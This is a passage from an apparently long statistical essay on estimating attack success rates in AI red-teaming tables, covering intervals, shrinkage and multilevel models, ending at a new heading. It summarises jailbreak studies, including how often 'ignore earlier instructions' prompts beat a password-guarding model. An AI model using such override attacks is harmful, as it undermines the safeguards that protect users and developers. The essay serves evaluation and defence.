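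Even a good upper limit applies only to a single attempt, and attackers can keep trying. If the true rate is 1%, which is roughly the upper limit after 299 clean trials, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study this problem for AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. In one example, an agent fails ten out of ten trials at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

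### Hiding and merging small cells

A table full of intervals as wide as 0–49% is hard to read, and leaving out cells below a minimum size makes it easier. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as loosely based on the simulations. In the constructed table, this rule would remove F, G and H, so nobody could mistake G for the worst cell or H for a safe one.

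But readers can easily mistake a blank cell for one with no problem. A developer will also want to read G's three successful attacks, whatever the true rate is. A report that omits the rate should therefore still list the successful attacks and mark the cell as tested too little.

The minimum for reporting a cell's rate should be a number of trials, not successes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects malicious instructions hidden in text, withholds its estimate of how severe a detector's misses are when there are fewer than ten. That is reasonable because the estimate is calculated from the misses alone. Requiring ten successes before reporting an attack success rate would hide a cell with no successes in 500 trials, even though that result is strong evidence of a low rate. It would also bias the reported rates upward, because a cell is more likely to reach ten successes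 if its rate came out high by chance. A minimum number of trials, fixed before testing, avoids both problems.

Another option is to merge small cells into a category called "other". F, G and H together have 3 successes in 21 trials, a rate of 14% with a Wilson interval of 5–35%. The interval is narrower than G's, but merging hides G, the cell with the highest observed rate, in a group whose observed rate is slightly below average. The merged rate also depends on how the red team divided its trials. If the team had run 20 trials on G and 12 had succeeded, G's observed rate would still be 60%, but the rate for "other" would be 33%.

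Merging also requires a stronger form of the assumption that separate estimates were meant to avoid. Using 14% as the estimate for each of the three cells is complete pooling, which treats their true rates as identical rather than just similar. The merged figure is easier to defend as an average over a group that somebody cares about, such as all transformations of one attack, than as a rate for whichever cells were left over.

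Maple and colleagues publish averages of this more useful kind. When they sent the Violent Crimes prompts without an attack, 3 of 192 responses were unsafe, with 24 responses from each of eight systems. The Wilson interval for the average is 0.5–4.5%, if the responses are independent. At least five of the eight systems must have had no unsafe responses, but the Wilson interval for each of those systems is 0–14%. All three unsafe responses could have come from one system, which would then have a rate of 12.5%. The average is fairly precise, but a buyer can't tell from it how safe any one system is.

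The simplest of these practices is to print the counts and an interval beside every rate. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of AI agents in hacking contests, does this for the success rates of different attack techniques. One technique has a rate of 100% from a single attempt, with an interval of 20.7–100%, and another has 67% from three attempts, with an interval of 20.8–93.9%. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from the single attempt. But printing the uncertainty evidently doesn't stop people from comparing the percentages, because the table's caption still says that these techniques have higher success rates than the common ones. The data give little support for that comparison, since the most common technique succeeded in 6 of 18 attempts, for which the Wilson interval is 16–56%.

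Without the counts, though, a reader can't check a reported result. Kaur's template for reporting a clean result includes the exact number of harmful events, the exact number of trials and a definition of a trial. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful events and trials.

### Cells that can be neither ranked nor cleared

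Reported in this way, the constructed table supports very few conclusions. These are the Wilson intervals for all eight cells:

| Cell | Successes / trials | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 / 120 | 20.0% | 14–28% |
| B | 12 / 80 | 15.0% | 9–24% |
| C | 9 / 40 | 22.5% | 12–38% |
| D | 3 / 24 | 12.5% | 4–31% |
| E | 6 / 20 | 30.0% | 15–52% |
| F | 0 / 12 | 0.0% | 0–24% |
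| G | 3 / 5 | 60.0% | 23–88% |
| H | 0 / 4 | 0.0% | 0–49% |

Every one of these intervals includes 24%, so none of them alone rules out a true rate of 24% for its cell. This doesn't show that the cells have equal rates, since two intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison finds a difference. G probably has a higher true rate than A, but G's interval runs from a little above average to almost certain success, and it overlaps the interval for H, at the opposite end of the ranking.

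None of the cells can be cleared either, if clearing means ruling out a true rate of 20%. F and H had no successes but were tested too few times to rule it out, and A and B had too many successes despite plenty of trials.

More trials would help, but ranking cells takes far more trials than showing that a cell's harm rate is low. Kaur calculates that 299 clean trials can rule out a harm rate of 1%, but that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts in each cell. An analyst who uses only a cell's own trials has to accept that most small cells will stay unresolved and will be almost no help to a developer who must choose what to fix this week.

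## The case for partial pooling

Suppose the red team adds a ninth cell to the constructed table and asks an analyst to guess its true rate before running any trials. The other eight cells have 57 successes in 305 trials on the same system, so a sensible guess would be near 19%. An analyst who refuses to use those cells has no reason to prefer 19% to 50% or 90%. If the team then runs five trials and three succeed, the guess should rise, but a jump to 60% would be odd because it would ignore the other 305 trials.

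Partial pooling estimates each cell's attack success rate using results from the other cells as well as its own. Each estimate lies between the cell's observed rate and the group's rate. The more trials a cell has, the closer its estimate stays to its observed rate.

### Stein's theorem

A mathematical result in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein, 1956) supports the idea. It concerns several unknown quantities, each measured once with independent, normally distributed error of the same known size. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that with three or more quantities, but not with one or two, some other method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are.

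The reason is that measurement error spreads the measurements out. On average, they lie further from any fixed point than the true values do, so pulling them all in a little tends to reduce the total error. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula for how far to pull. If there are p quantities, the error variance is 1, and S is the sum of the squared measurements, the formula multiplies every measurement by

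1 − (p−2)/S

The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of p. The James–Stein estimates always have a lower expected error. This version shrinks the measurements towards zero, and its expected error falls to 2 if all the true values are zero. Any other point chosen in advance would work too. Later versions shrink towards the average of the measurements, which replaces p−2 with p−3 because the average must also be estimated from the data.

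### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to use the result. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried to persuade them with a baseball example. They used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is hits divided by at-bats, so each player is like a cell with 45 trials. The player's average over the rest of the season, several hundred at-bats for most players, stands in for the true rate.

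The method needed players with equal numbers of at-bats. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected the method to have difficulty with an extreme case. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

The formula moved each player's estimate 79% of the way to the group average, on a scale Efron and Morris chose so that the error variance would barely depend on the player's true average. Clemente's estimate fell from .400 to .290, and the estimate for Max Alvis, the weakest hitter so far, rose from .156 to .239. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5, and the new estimate was more accurate than the old one for 15 of the 18 players.

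Complete pooling, which predicts the group average for everyone, would have achieved most of this gain, because professional hitters differ little compared with the noise in 45 at-bats. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compared the methods on the original scale. The mean squared error was 0.0042 for the players' own early averages, 0.0013 for the group average, and 0.0012 for the James–Stein estimates. Efron and Morris also say they chose their examples because they expected the method to work well on them. The factor of 3.5 is therefore a poor guide to what a red team would gain.

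### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, but the size of the improvement depends on how similar the true values are. Efron and Morris give an upper limit on the expected total error for k quantities shrunk towards their own average:

k − (k−3)² / (k−3+D)

Here D is the sum of the squared differences between the true values and their average, in units of the error variance. For eight quantities with identical true values, D is zero and the limit is 3, compared with 8 for the raw measurements. If the true values vary about as much as the errors do, D is about 7 and the guaranteed reduction is 26%. If they vary three times as much, the guaranteed reduction is about 5%. Shrinking unrelated quantities doesn't increase the total error, but it barely reduces it.

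The theorem does not guarantee a better estimate for each quantity. Stein pointed out that for someone who cares about only one quantity, the others "cannot make our task any easier", so the gain in the total has to come with a larger expected error for some individual quantities. Clemente was one of the three players whose estimates got worse. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so his early average was .054 too high and the shrunk estimate .056 too low. In the worst case, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for a single quantity by about k/4, or 4.6 for 18 players. These larger individual errors are the basis for the objection that pooling can hide a true weak spot.

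Replacing the normal distribution of abilities with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values more likely, can reduce this problem. When Pericchi and Perez did this, Clemente's estimate rose to .314, and the mean squared error over all players fell by 5%.

In practice, partial pooling may make few individual estimates worse. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applied the method to experiments comparing several versions of a product and found that it made the estimates more accurate for 85% to 90% of the versions. The gains began with three versions and were close to their full size by about ten.

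The theorem concerns squared error summed over cells, which treats every cell as equally important, but a developer may care most about the largest single mistake. Stein noted that little or no improvement may be possible by that standard. The theorem also assumes normal errors of known size, a reasonable approximation for 45 at-bats but a bad one for five trials. The case for pooling small cells therefore has to rest on a model of how true rates vary.

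### Two formulas for the pooled estimate

The simplest such model assumes that the true rates of all the cells come from one beta distribution. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1), and its mean, μ, is α/(α+β). If a cell has a true rate of p, the probability of k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k(1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives the posterior:

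p^(k+α−1) (1−p)^(n−k+β−1)

This is another beta distribution, with parameters k+α and n−k+β, and its mean is the pooled estimate:

(k+α) / (n+α+β)

It is as if the cell had already had α successes and β failures before testing began. If M stands for α+β, the estimate is also a weighted average of the cell's own rate and the group mean:

n/(n+M) × k/n + M/(n+M) × μ

M is the prior weight, measured in trials. A cell with n = M trials gets an estimate halfway between its own rate and the group mean. The Bayesian interval used earlier for single cells comes from the same formula with α and β both fixed at 1, which sets the group mean to 50% and the prior weight to two trials. Partial pooling replaces those arbitrary numbers with ones estimated from the table.

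The normal version leads to the same place. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rates around μ, and let σ² be the variance of a single trial, so that a cell's observed rate has a sampling variance of σ²/n. Suppose the estimate puts a weight w on the cell's own rate and 1−w on the group mean. Sampling error in the cell's rate then contributes w²σ²/n to the expected squared error, and the cell's real difference from the group contributes (1−w)²τ². The sum is smallest when

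w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

If sampling error is large compared with the real differences between cells, w is close to zero and the estimate is close to the group mean. Complete pooling is the case τ = 0, and no pooling is the limit as τ becomes very large. The two formulas agree exactly because σ²/τ² equals M for a beta distribution, so w = n/(n+M).

When every cell has the same number of trials, shrinkage moves the estimates closer together but leaves their order unchanged. With unequal numbers, the order can change. Efron and Morris show this with toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above what the city's age distribution would predict, but its standard error was 30 points, and the estimate shrank to 3.5%. The next highest was 21% above its prediction with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate shrank only to 19%.

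### Estimating how much the cells differ

The analyst still has to estimate μ and M, or equivalently μ and τ. The group mean μ is easy to estimate, and the overall rate of 18.7% is adequate here. M depends on how much the true rates differ, which can't be observed directly, so the analyst has to work out how much of the variation in the observed rates sampling error can explain.

The method of moments does this by comparing the observed variation with the amount expected from chance. For each cell, take the difference between its successes and the number expected at the overall rate, square it, and divide by the binomial variance. The sum over cells is

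X² = Σ (k − nμ)² / (nμ(1−μ))

If all J cells had the same true rate, X² would average about J−1, which is 7 for the constructed table. It is actually 12.8. Real differences between cells multiply each cell's variance by 1 + (n−1)/(M+1), and solving for the M that would produce the observed X² gives

M + 1 = (N − Σn²/N − (J−1)) / (X² − (J−1))

where N is the total number of trials. For the constructed table this is (305 − 77.2 − 7)/(12.8 − 7), or about 38, so the prior weight M is about 37 trials. The corresponding values of α and β are 6.9 and 30.0, and τ is 6.3 percentage points.

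Treating an estimated distribution of true rates as known is called empirical Bayes. A full Bayesian analysis instead gives μ and M their own priors and computes a posterior for μ, M and the cells' true rates together. The documentation of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, includes such an analysis of the baseball data. It uses the same beta model, with a uniform prior on μ and a prior on M that favours small values. Stan then draws thousands of plausible combinations of μ, M and the 18 players' true averages, and the analyst summarises each player's draws.

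### The eight cells after pooling

With a prior weight of 37 trials and a group mean of 18.7%, the calculation for G is (3 + 6.9)/(5 + 37), or about 24%. G's own rate gets a weight of 5/42, or 12%. The other cells work the same way:

| Cell | Successes / trials | Observed rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 / 120 | 20.0% | 76% | 19.7% | 14–26% |
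| B | 12 / 80 | 15.0% | 68% | 16.2% | 10–23% |
| C | 9 / 40 | 22.5% | 52% | 20.7% | 12–30% |
| D | 3 / 24 | 12.5% | 39% | 16.3% | 8–26% |
| E | 6 / 20 | 30.0% | 35% | 22.7% | 13–34% |
| F | 0 / 12 | 0.0% | 25% | 14.1% | 6–25% |
| G | 3 / 5 | 60.0% | 12% | 23.6% | 12–37% |
| H | 0 / 4 | 0.0% | 10% | 16.9% | 7–30% |

The observed rates ran from 0% to 60%, but the estimates run only from 14% to 24%. A's estimate is almost the same as its observed rate. G still has the highest estimate, but it is now less than one percentage point ahead of E, which has four times as many trials. The two cells with no successes now have different estimates, because twelve failures are stronger evidence of a low rate than four. H has a slightly higher estimate than B, although B had twelve successes in 80 trials and H had none in four. B's trials are good evidence that its rate is somewhat below average, but H's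 are too few to be much evidence of anything.

Pooling also makes the intervals much narrower for the small cells. G's Wilson interval was 23–88%, and H's was 0–49%. The main benefit is that the smallest cells no longer look like the best and worst ones. All eight posterior intervals still contain the overall rate, so we can't tell which cells are really worse.

If the model is right, these estimates also need no separate correction for the winner's curse. The posterior already accounts for how often an average cell produces three successes in five by luck, and picking G out of the table afterwards doesn't change the posterior.

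### Tests on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of estimate on AI benchmarks, measuring the accuracy of four small language models on narrow topics within large sets of questions. Their method uses the normal weight given above, but shrinks each topic's estimate towards a regression prediction instead of an overall average. They drew small samples from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the resulting estimates with the accuracy on the whole dataset.

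On multiple-choice questions, pooling reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with estimates from each topic's own questions, and by 20% compared with the regression alone. It helped most where topics had few questions. On a set of text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, the topics' own averages were already very accurate, and pooling slightly increased the error. A 30% reduction is a more realistic expectation than the baseball result, though attack success may vary more sharply between cells than accuracy does between topics.

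Safety researchers have started to adopt these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends partial pooling for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. Its rule of thumb for conventional tests is at least 20 to 30 data points per group, and F, G and H all have fewer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending tests early on items whose results are already clear. This makes sample sizes uneven, and the paper argues that pooling is especially useful when they are.

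An analyst can also use the data to help decide whether to pool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on five biology tasks. The study fitted some models that treated the tasks as unrelated and others that partially pooled them, then chose a pooled model using cross-validation, which checks how well each model predicts observations left out of the fitting. But this check may be weak in a small table. Pericchi and Perez found that it barely distinguished between their models of the 18 baseball players, and gave slightly better scores to the ones that predicted less accurately.

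### What goes wrong with few cells

Eight is a small number of cells for estimating a spread. The problem is clearest when X² is below J−1. The observed rates then vary less than expected from chance alone, so the moment formula gives a negative variance. Analysts replace it with zero, which results in complete pooling.

An estimated spread of zero would be right if the cells were identical, but it also happens when they aren't. If eight cells of equal size have true rates that vary as much as their sampling errors, the estimated spread under the normal model will still be zero about one time in six.

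The constructed table comes close to this failure. Maximum likelihood, another standard method, estimates the spread as the value that makes the observed counts most probable, which for this table is zero. The counts are about 2.3 times as probable if all eight cells share one true rate as with a prior weight of 37 trials. The two methods disagree because the moment formula equally weights each cell's distance from the mean, measured in standard errors, and G alone contributes 5.6 of the 12.8 total. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to the large cells, whose rates are close together.

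Under complete pooling, G's estimate would be 18.7%, with an interval of about 15–23%. G's rate would then appear to be known more precisely than the rate estimated from A's 120 trials alone, even though G had only five trials, three of them successful.

The moment estimate is also fragile. If the judge had marked one of G's three successes as a failure, the prior weight would be 122 trials instead of 37, and G's estimate would be 19%. The following table shows how much the estimates for small cells depend on the prior weight.

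| Prior weight in trials | Estimate for A | Estimate for G | Estimate for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.9% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| 37 | 19.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.0% |
| Unlimited (complete pooling) | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% |

The posterior intervals given earlier are too narrow because they ignore this uncertainty, treating the prior weight as exactly 37 and the group mean as exactly 18.7%. More cells help, but perhaps less than one might hope. Stan's analysis of 18 players and 810 at-bats gave an 80% interval of roughly 25 to 225 for the prior weight. A player's own 45 at-bats count for nearly twice as much as the group at the lower end of that interval, and only a fifth as much at the upper end. Fogliato and colleagues had at least 40 topics in each dataset, and their nominal 95% intervals still contained the true accuracy somewhat less often than they should, though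 most did so at least 90% of the time.

### Putting a prior on the spread

The full Bayesian approach deals with both problems by averaging over possible spreads instead of choosing one. It weights each spread by its prior probability and by how well it fits the counts. A spread of zero is then only the low end of the range averaged over, and uncertainty about the spread widens the cells' intervals.

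For the constructed table, suppose the prior on τ is half of a normal curve, centred on zero, with a scale of 10 percentage points. Under this prior, τ has a 68% chance of being below 10 points and a 95% chance of being below 20. With a uniform prior on the group mean, the posterior median for τ is about 4 points, and there is a 95% chance that τ is below about 13. G's estimate barely changes, at 23%, and H's stays at 17%. But the upper end of G's interval rises from 37% to about 46%, while the lower end stays near 12%. The plug-in interval had left out a real possibility that the cells differ a lot and that G is a serious weakness.

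Statisticians disagree about which prior to use. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) found serious problems with the inverse-gamma distribution, then a common default, and recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or a half-t (which has a longer tail than the half-normal) when there are few groups. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) argued for the half-Cauchy, which has a very long tail. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal with a scale of 1. For analysts who want a single best estimate of the spread, it suggests a prior that keeps the estimate above zero but lets it come as close to zero as the data require.

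Some models instead put the prior on the prior weight, M. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the beta model separately to each task domain, with a gamma distribution for M.

The choice of model and prior can matter when there are few cells. Stan's documentation estimates Clemente's batting average as .32 with the beta model and its prior on M, but .29 with a normal distribution of log-odds and a half-normal prior on their spread. A red team can make the choice less arbitrary by working out what a given spread implies for the cells' success rates. On the log-odds scale, a spread of 1 around a rate of 18.7% puts about two thirds of the cells between 8% and 38%. If earlier tests of similar systems showed that much variation, the prior should allow for it. If another reasonable prior changes the estimates for the small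 cells a lot, the report should give both sets of estimates.

All these calculations shrink every cell towards the same average, although cells that share an attack type or harm category may be more alike than cells that don't. A model with several crossed factors can shrink each cell towards a more suitable rate.

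## Multilevel models for tables crossed by harm, attack and transformation

If Crescendo succeeds often against almost every harm category, the estimate for a Crescendo cell with five trials should shrink towards the usual rate for Crescendo rather than the rate for the whole table. A multilevel model can do this by giving each harm category, attack type and transformation its own effect on the success rate and estimating from the data how much each kind of effect varies.

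### Building the model one step at a time

Take the cell for harm category h, attack type a and transformation t, with k successes in n trials. The model starts with the binomial distribution:

k ~ Binomial(n, p)

The tilde means "follows the distribution", and p is the cell's true rate. The rest of the model describes the log-odds of p, written logit p. The simplest version, logit p = μ, is complete pooling. The next version adds an effect C for each cell:

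logit p = μ + C(h,a,t)

If the cell effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread estimated from the data, the model partially pools the cells as in the previous section, but on the log-odds scale instead of with a beta distribution.

The third version adds effects for the harm category, the attack type and the transformation:

logit p = μ + H(h) + A(a) + T(t) + C(h,a,t)

Effects that add on the log-odds scale multiply the odds. An attack effect of 0.69 doubles the odds of success for every harm category, so it raises a 5% success rate to 9.5% and a 40% success rate to 57%.

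Attacks may not work so evenly. Translation might do little for most attacks but a lot for Crescendo, or role-play might help with privacy requests and not with weapons. The full model therefore has an effect for each pair:

logit p = μ + H(h) + A(a) + T(t) + HA(h,a) + HT(h,t) + AT(a,t) + C(h,a,t)

The last term now covers only what is specific to the exact combination, such as phishing requests in Welsh made with Crescendo. Each of the seven sets of effects has a normal distribution centred on zero, with its own spread. A large spread for HA means the best attack differs between harm categories. A spread near zero for AT means the model has in effect dropped the interactions between attacks and transformations.

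For a table with 11 harms, 11 attacks and 5 transformations, the model has 27 single effects, 231 pair effects and 605 cell effects. An ordinary regression could not estimate these 863 effects from 605 cells. The multilevel model can, because the seven distributions keep each effect near zero unless the trials provide good evidence for moving it. Some cells must have several trials, because if every cell had exactly one, a cell effect could not be distinguished from chance.

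This model crosses harms and attacks, so one Crescendo effect applies to all harm categories. Some published models are nested instead. Luettgau and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute team behind the HiBayES framework, compare two LLMs on coding and reasoning tests. Their statistical model nests domain effects within each LLM and test effects within each domain, so the coding effect for one LLM is separate from the coding effect for the other. A red team that nested attacks within harms in the same way would learn nothing about Crescendo against weapons requests from its success against phishing requests.

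### Estimating a cell with no trials

The table below is another constructed example. Each tested cell has 100 trials, and nobody has tried Crescendo on phishing requests.

| Harm category | Single prompt | Crescendo | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 15% | not tested | 40% |
| Privacy | 6% | 33% | 11% |
| Weapons | 5% | 11% | 19% |

Pooling towards a single average would give the empty cell the overall rate of 17.5%, which is probably too low. Phishing has the highest rate in both columns where it was tested, and Crescendo succeeds more often than a single prompt in both rows where it was tested.

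If log-odds were simply the sum of a row effect and a column effect, least squares would give the missing value in a three-by-three table as

x = (3R + 3C − G) / 4

R is the sum of the tested log-odds in the empty cell's row, C is the sum in its column, and G is the sum over all eight tested cells. The sums are −2.14, −2.80 and −14.18, so x is −0.16, a rate of 46%, which is higher than the rate in any tested cell.

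Sampling error in the eight tested cells gives this estimate a variance of about 0.10 on the log-odds scale and a 95% interval of 31–61%. That interval is much too narrow because it assumes that row and column effects explain all the true variation between cells. The tested cells suggest that they don't, since Crescendo does far better than automated search on privacy requests but worse on weapons requests. A moment calculation like the one in the previous section gives a spread of about 0.5 for these interactions.

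The spread of the interactions widens the interval in two ways. The empty cell's own interaction adds 0.25 to the variance. The interactions in the tested cells distort the estimated row and column effects, which adds another 0.31. With both included, the interval becomes 15–81%.

More trials in the other eight cells would hardly narrow the interval, which would still be 16–79% even with unlimited trials. Adding more harms and attacks would help somewhat because the distortions would average out, but a table large enough to determine the row and column effects exactly would still leave an interval of 24–69%. Only trials in the empty cell itself can narrow it further.

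A full multilevel model would also shrink the row and column effects, because three harms and three attacks are weak evidence of how far such effects extend. If the spread is 0.7 for both, which is roughly what we would estimate from this table, the estimate falls to about a third, with an interval of about 10–70%. If the red team then runs five trials and three succeed, the estimate rises to about 44%. Cell G had the same result in the earlier example, but its estimate was only 24% because it could move only towards the table's average.

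Interactions in real data can be this large. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, sent the same 363 attack prompts to four AI systems in US English and Mexican Spanish. The attack success rate fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish for Pixtral Large and from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5, and barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If nobody had tested Qwen Omni in Spanish, adding the average change for those three systems to its English rate of 31.2% would have predicted about 23%. Its actual Spanish rate was 35.6%, the highest of the four, whereas Pixtral Large had the highest rate in English.

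### Correcting for an uneven testing plan

Government statisticians faced the problem of small cells long before red teams did. Fay and Herriot (1979), in *Estimates of Income for Small Places*, estimated income per head for American places with fewer than 1,000 people, where census samples were small. They predicted each place's income from a regression on county income, tax records and house values, and shrank the place's own sample figure towards this prediction. Their approach is now a standard method of small-area estimation. In a red-team table, the harm, attack and transformation effects supply the prediction for each cell.

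Fay and Herriot also limited the shrinkage so that no final estimate was more than one standard error from the place's own figure. The same limit would keep cell G's estimate above about 43% if the standard error is calculated from the overall rate. This helps protect a truly unusual cell from too much shrinkage, but leaves more noise in the others.

Pollsters use multilevel models for a related purpose. A poll may reach too many old people and too few young ones, so they first estimate opinion in each small group, such as young women in Ohio, and then average the groups according to their share of the population. This is multilevel regression with poststratification. For an attack type, the calculation is

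adjusted rate = Σ w p̂ / Σ w

where the sum covers all cells that use the attack, p̂ is the model's estimate for a cell and w is the cell's weight in the population of interest.

The adjustment matters because red teams rarely test every attack on the same mixture of harms. In this constructed example, the team ran attack X mostly on phishing requests and attack Y mostly on weapons requests:

| Attack | Phishing | Weapons | Raw rate | Rate with equal weights |
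|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 36 / 90 (40%) | 1 / 10 (10%) | 37% | 25% |
| Y | 5 / 10 (50%) | 18 / 90 (20%) | 23% | 35% |

Y has the higher success rate for both harms. X looks much stronger in the raw figures only because the team ran it mostly on the easier harm. Weighting the harms equally puts Y ahead, but it also puts half the weight on cells with ten trials, so the adjusted difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 10 points. Replacing the observed rates in those two cells with partially pooled estimates would make the adjusted rates less noisy. Partial pooling would also provide an estimate for any cell the team had not tested.

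The weights determine what is being estimated, and they can't be derived from the red-team results. Equal weights assume that an attacker is equally likely to pursue each harm. A developer with records of real misuse attempts could base the weights on those instead. Impossible combinations should get a weight of zero. If another reasonable set of weights changes which attack ranks first, the report should show both results.

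Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, made an adjustment of this kind with data from an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and later levels have stronger defences. The study randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings: an open-ended chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. It collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. But players chose their own attacks and could change them between levels. In the open-ended setting, 89% of players solved the first level and 0.7% solved the last. An attack type that was popular on the first level would therefore have a high raw success rate even if it worked no better than other types at the same level.

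Pfister and colleagues sorted the prompts into nine attack categories and estimated how often each would succeed if an attacker at a random level, facing a random model, had to use it. Each estimate averages the category's success rates across all combinations of level and model, using the same weights for every category. After this adjustment, attacks that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded about 50% of the time against the summariser and 20% against the open-ended chatbot. Pfister and colleagues explain that a summariser treats the player's text as material to summarise, so an attacker must first get it to treat the text as instructions.

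Pfister and colleagues pooled nothing in this analysis, and the sparse cells caused problems. Nine categories, three settings, three models and six levels make 486 cells. They left out the last level for lack of data. For disguised prompts, they adjusted for the level but not for the model. In a separate breakdown by level, categories that no player had tried got an interval of 0–100%. A multilevel model could have kept all of these cells, though with wide intervals for the empty ones.

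Neither method would correct for differences that the data don't record. If skilled players prefer certain attacks, those attacks will look more effective than they are. The rates also come only from the last prompt of each player's attempt at a level. A player who fails twenty times and then succeeds counts as one success, so the results are more useful for comparing categories than for predicting how often a single prompt will work.

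### Practical choices

An analyst first has to decide which effects share a spread estimated from the data. Statisticians call these effects "varying" or "random", and the others "fixed". Estimating the spread is usually better for a factor with many levels, such as attack type in a large table. When a factor has only a few levels, the data contain little information about the spread.

A spread estimated from only a few groups is imprecise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated a spread of 0.21 on the log-odds scale across three risk domains and 0.27 across five target systems, and concluded that the choice of domain matters nearly as much as the choice of system. But even before allowing for sampling error, the underlying spread could be about 0.1 to 1.3 for domains and 0.2 to 0.8 for systems, so the data can't settle which factor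 matters more in general.

When each level has many trials, fixed and varying effects give nearly the same estimates for the levels tested. When trials are few, a reasonable compromise is to estimate the spread between levels and use a prior based on earlier red-team results. Predicting the success rate of an untried attack type requires an estimate of the spread across attack types, because fixed effects describe only the attacks in the table.

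Priors on the seven spreads need checking together, because priors that look harmless individually can together imply too wide a range of success rates. If each spread has a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, the variances add up and the cells' log-odds have a typical spread of √7, or about 2.6. Around a rate of 18.7%, that puts two thirds of cells between 2% and 77%. A scale of 0.5 for each gives 6% to 46%, which is closer to published heatmaps. Simulating a few tables from the priors before fitting the model (a prior predictive check) would reveal the problem.

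A prior can also be too tight. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between coding and reasoning scores a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. At a spread of 0.1, a difference above 0.3 on the log-odds scale would be unlikely, yet the estimated scores, 47% and 84%, differ by 1.8. The prior did not visibly distort these estimates because each domain had more than a thousand items. In a cell with five trials, the same prior would have nearly the same effect as complete pooling. With a cell spread of 0.1 and an overall rate of 18.7%, three successes in five would raise the estimate to only 19%.

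In ordinary logistic regression, if a cell with no successes has its own fixed effect, the best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity, and the software reports either an error or a huge negative number with a huge standard error. Cells where every attack succeeds cause the same problem in the positive direction. An estimated spread prevents this, but it also largely determines the estimated rate. For cell F, with no successes in twelve trials, the most probable rate is 13% if the spread is 0.5, 8% if it is 1 and 4% if it is 2. Before fitting the model, an analyst should remove combinations that could never work and check any transformation with no successes in any cell, because its code may be broken.

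Programs such as Stan make their draws in several independent runs, or chains. Luettgau and colleagues use four chains and list the usual checks. The R-hat statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, should be close to 1. The number of effective draws, which discounts draws that resemble earlier ones, should be large. There should be almost no divergences, which are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation failed. Divergences often occur when a spread is near zero, which can easily happen with small cells. A common remedy is the non-centred form, which writes each effect as σ × z, where σ is the spread and z has a standard normal distribution.

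Passing those checks means only that the computation worked. Posterior predictive checks test whether the model describes the data. The analyst simulates many tables from the fitted model, with the same number of trials in each cell as the real table, and compares them with the real one. If the red team found 40 cells with no successes and the simulated tables nearly always have fewer than 25, the model is missing something, perhaps a group of requests that the system always refuses. The highest rate in the table and the variation within each attack type are also worth comparing.

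If analysts choose between models by cross-validation, the data they leave out should match how they will use the model. Leaving out single trials tests predictions for cells that already have data, so to test predictions for empty cells, analysts need to leave out whole cells. An interaction might barely improve predictions for cells with data and still be essential for intervals that accurately reflect the uncertainty in empty ones.

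*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* compared models of its novice trial by adding up the log-probabilities that each gave to left-out results, so a higher score is better. Adding an effect for each participant raised the score from −363 to −309, which is strong evidence that participants differed. Pooling across the five tasks raised it only from −310.8 to −309.0, which is very little evidence on whether to pool tasks.

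### What published AI evaluations have pooled

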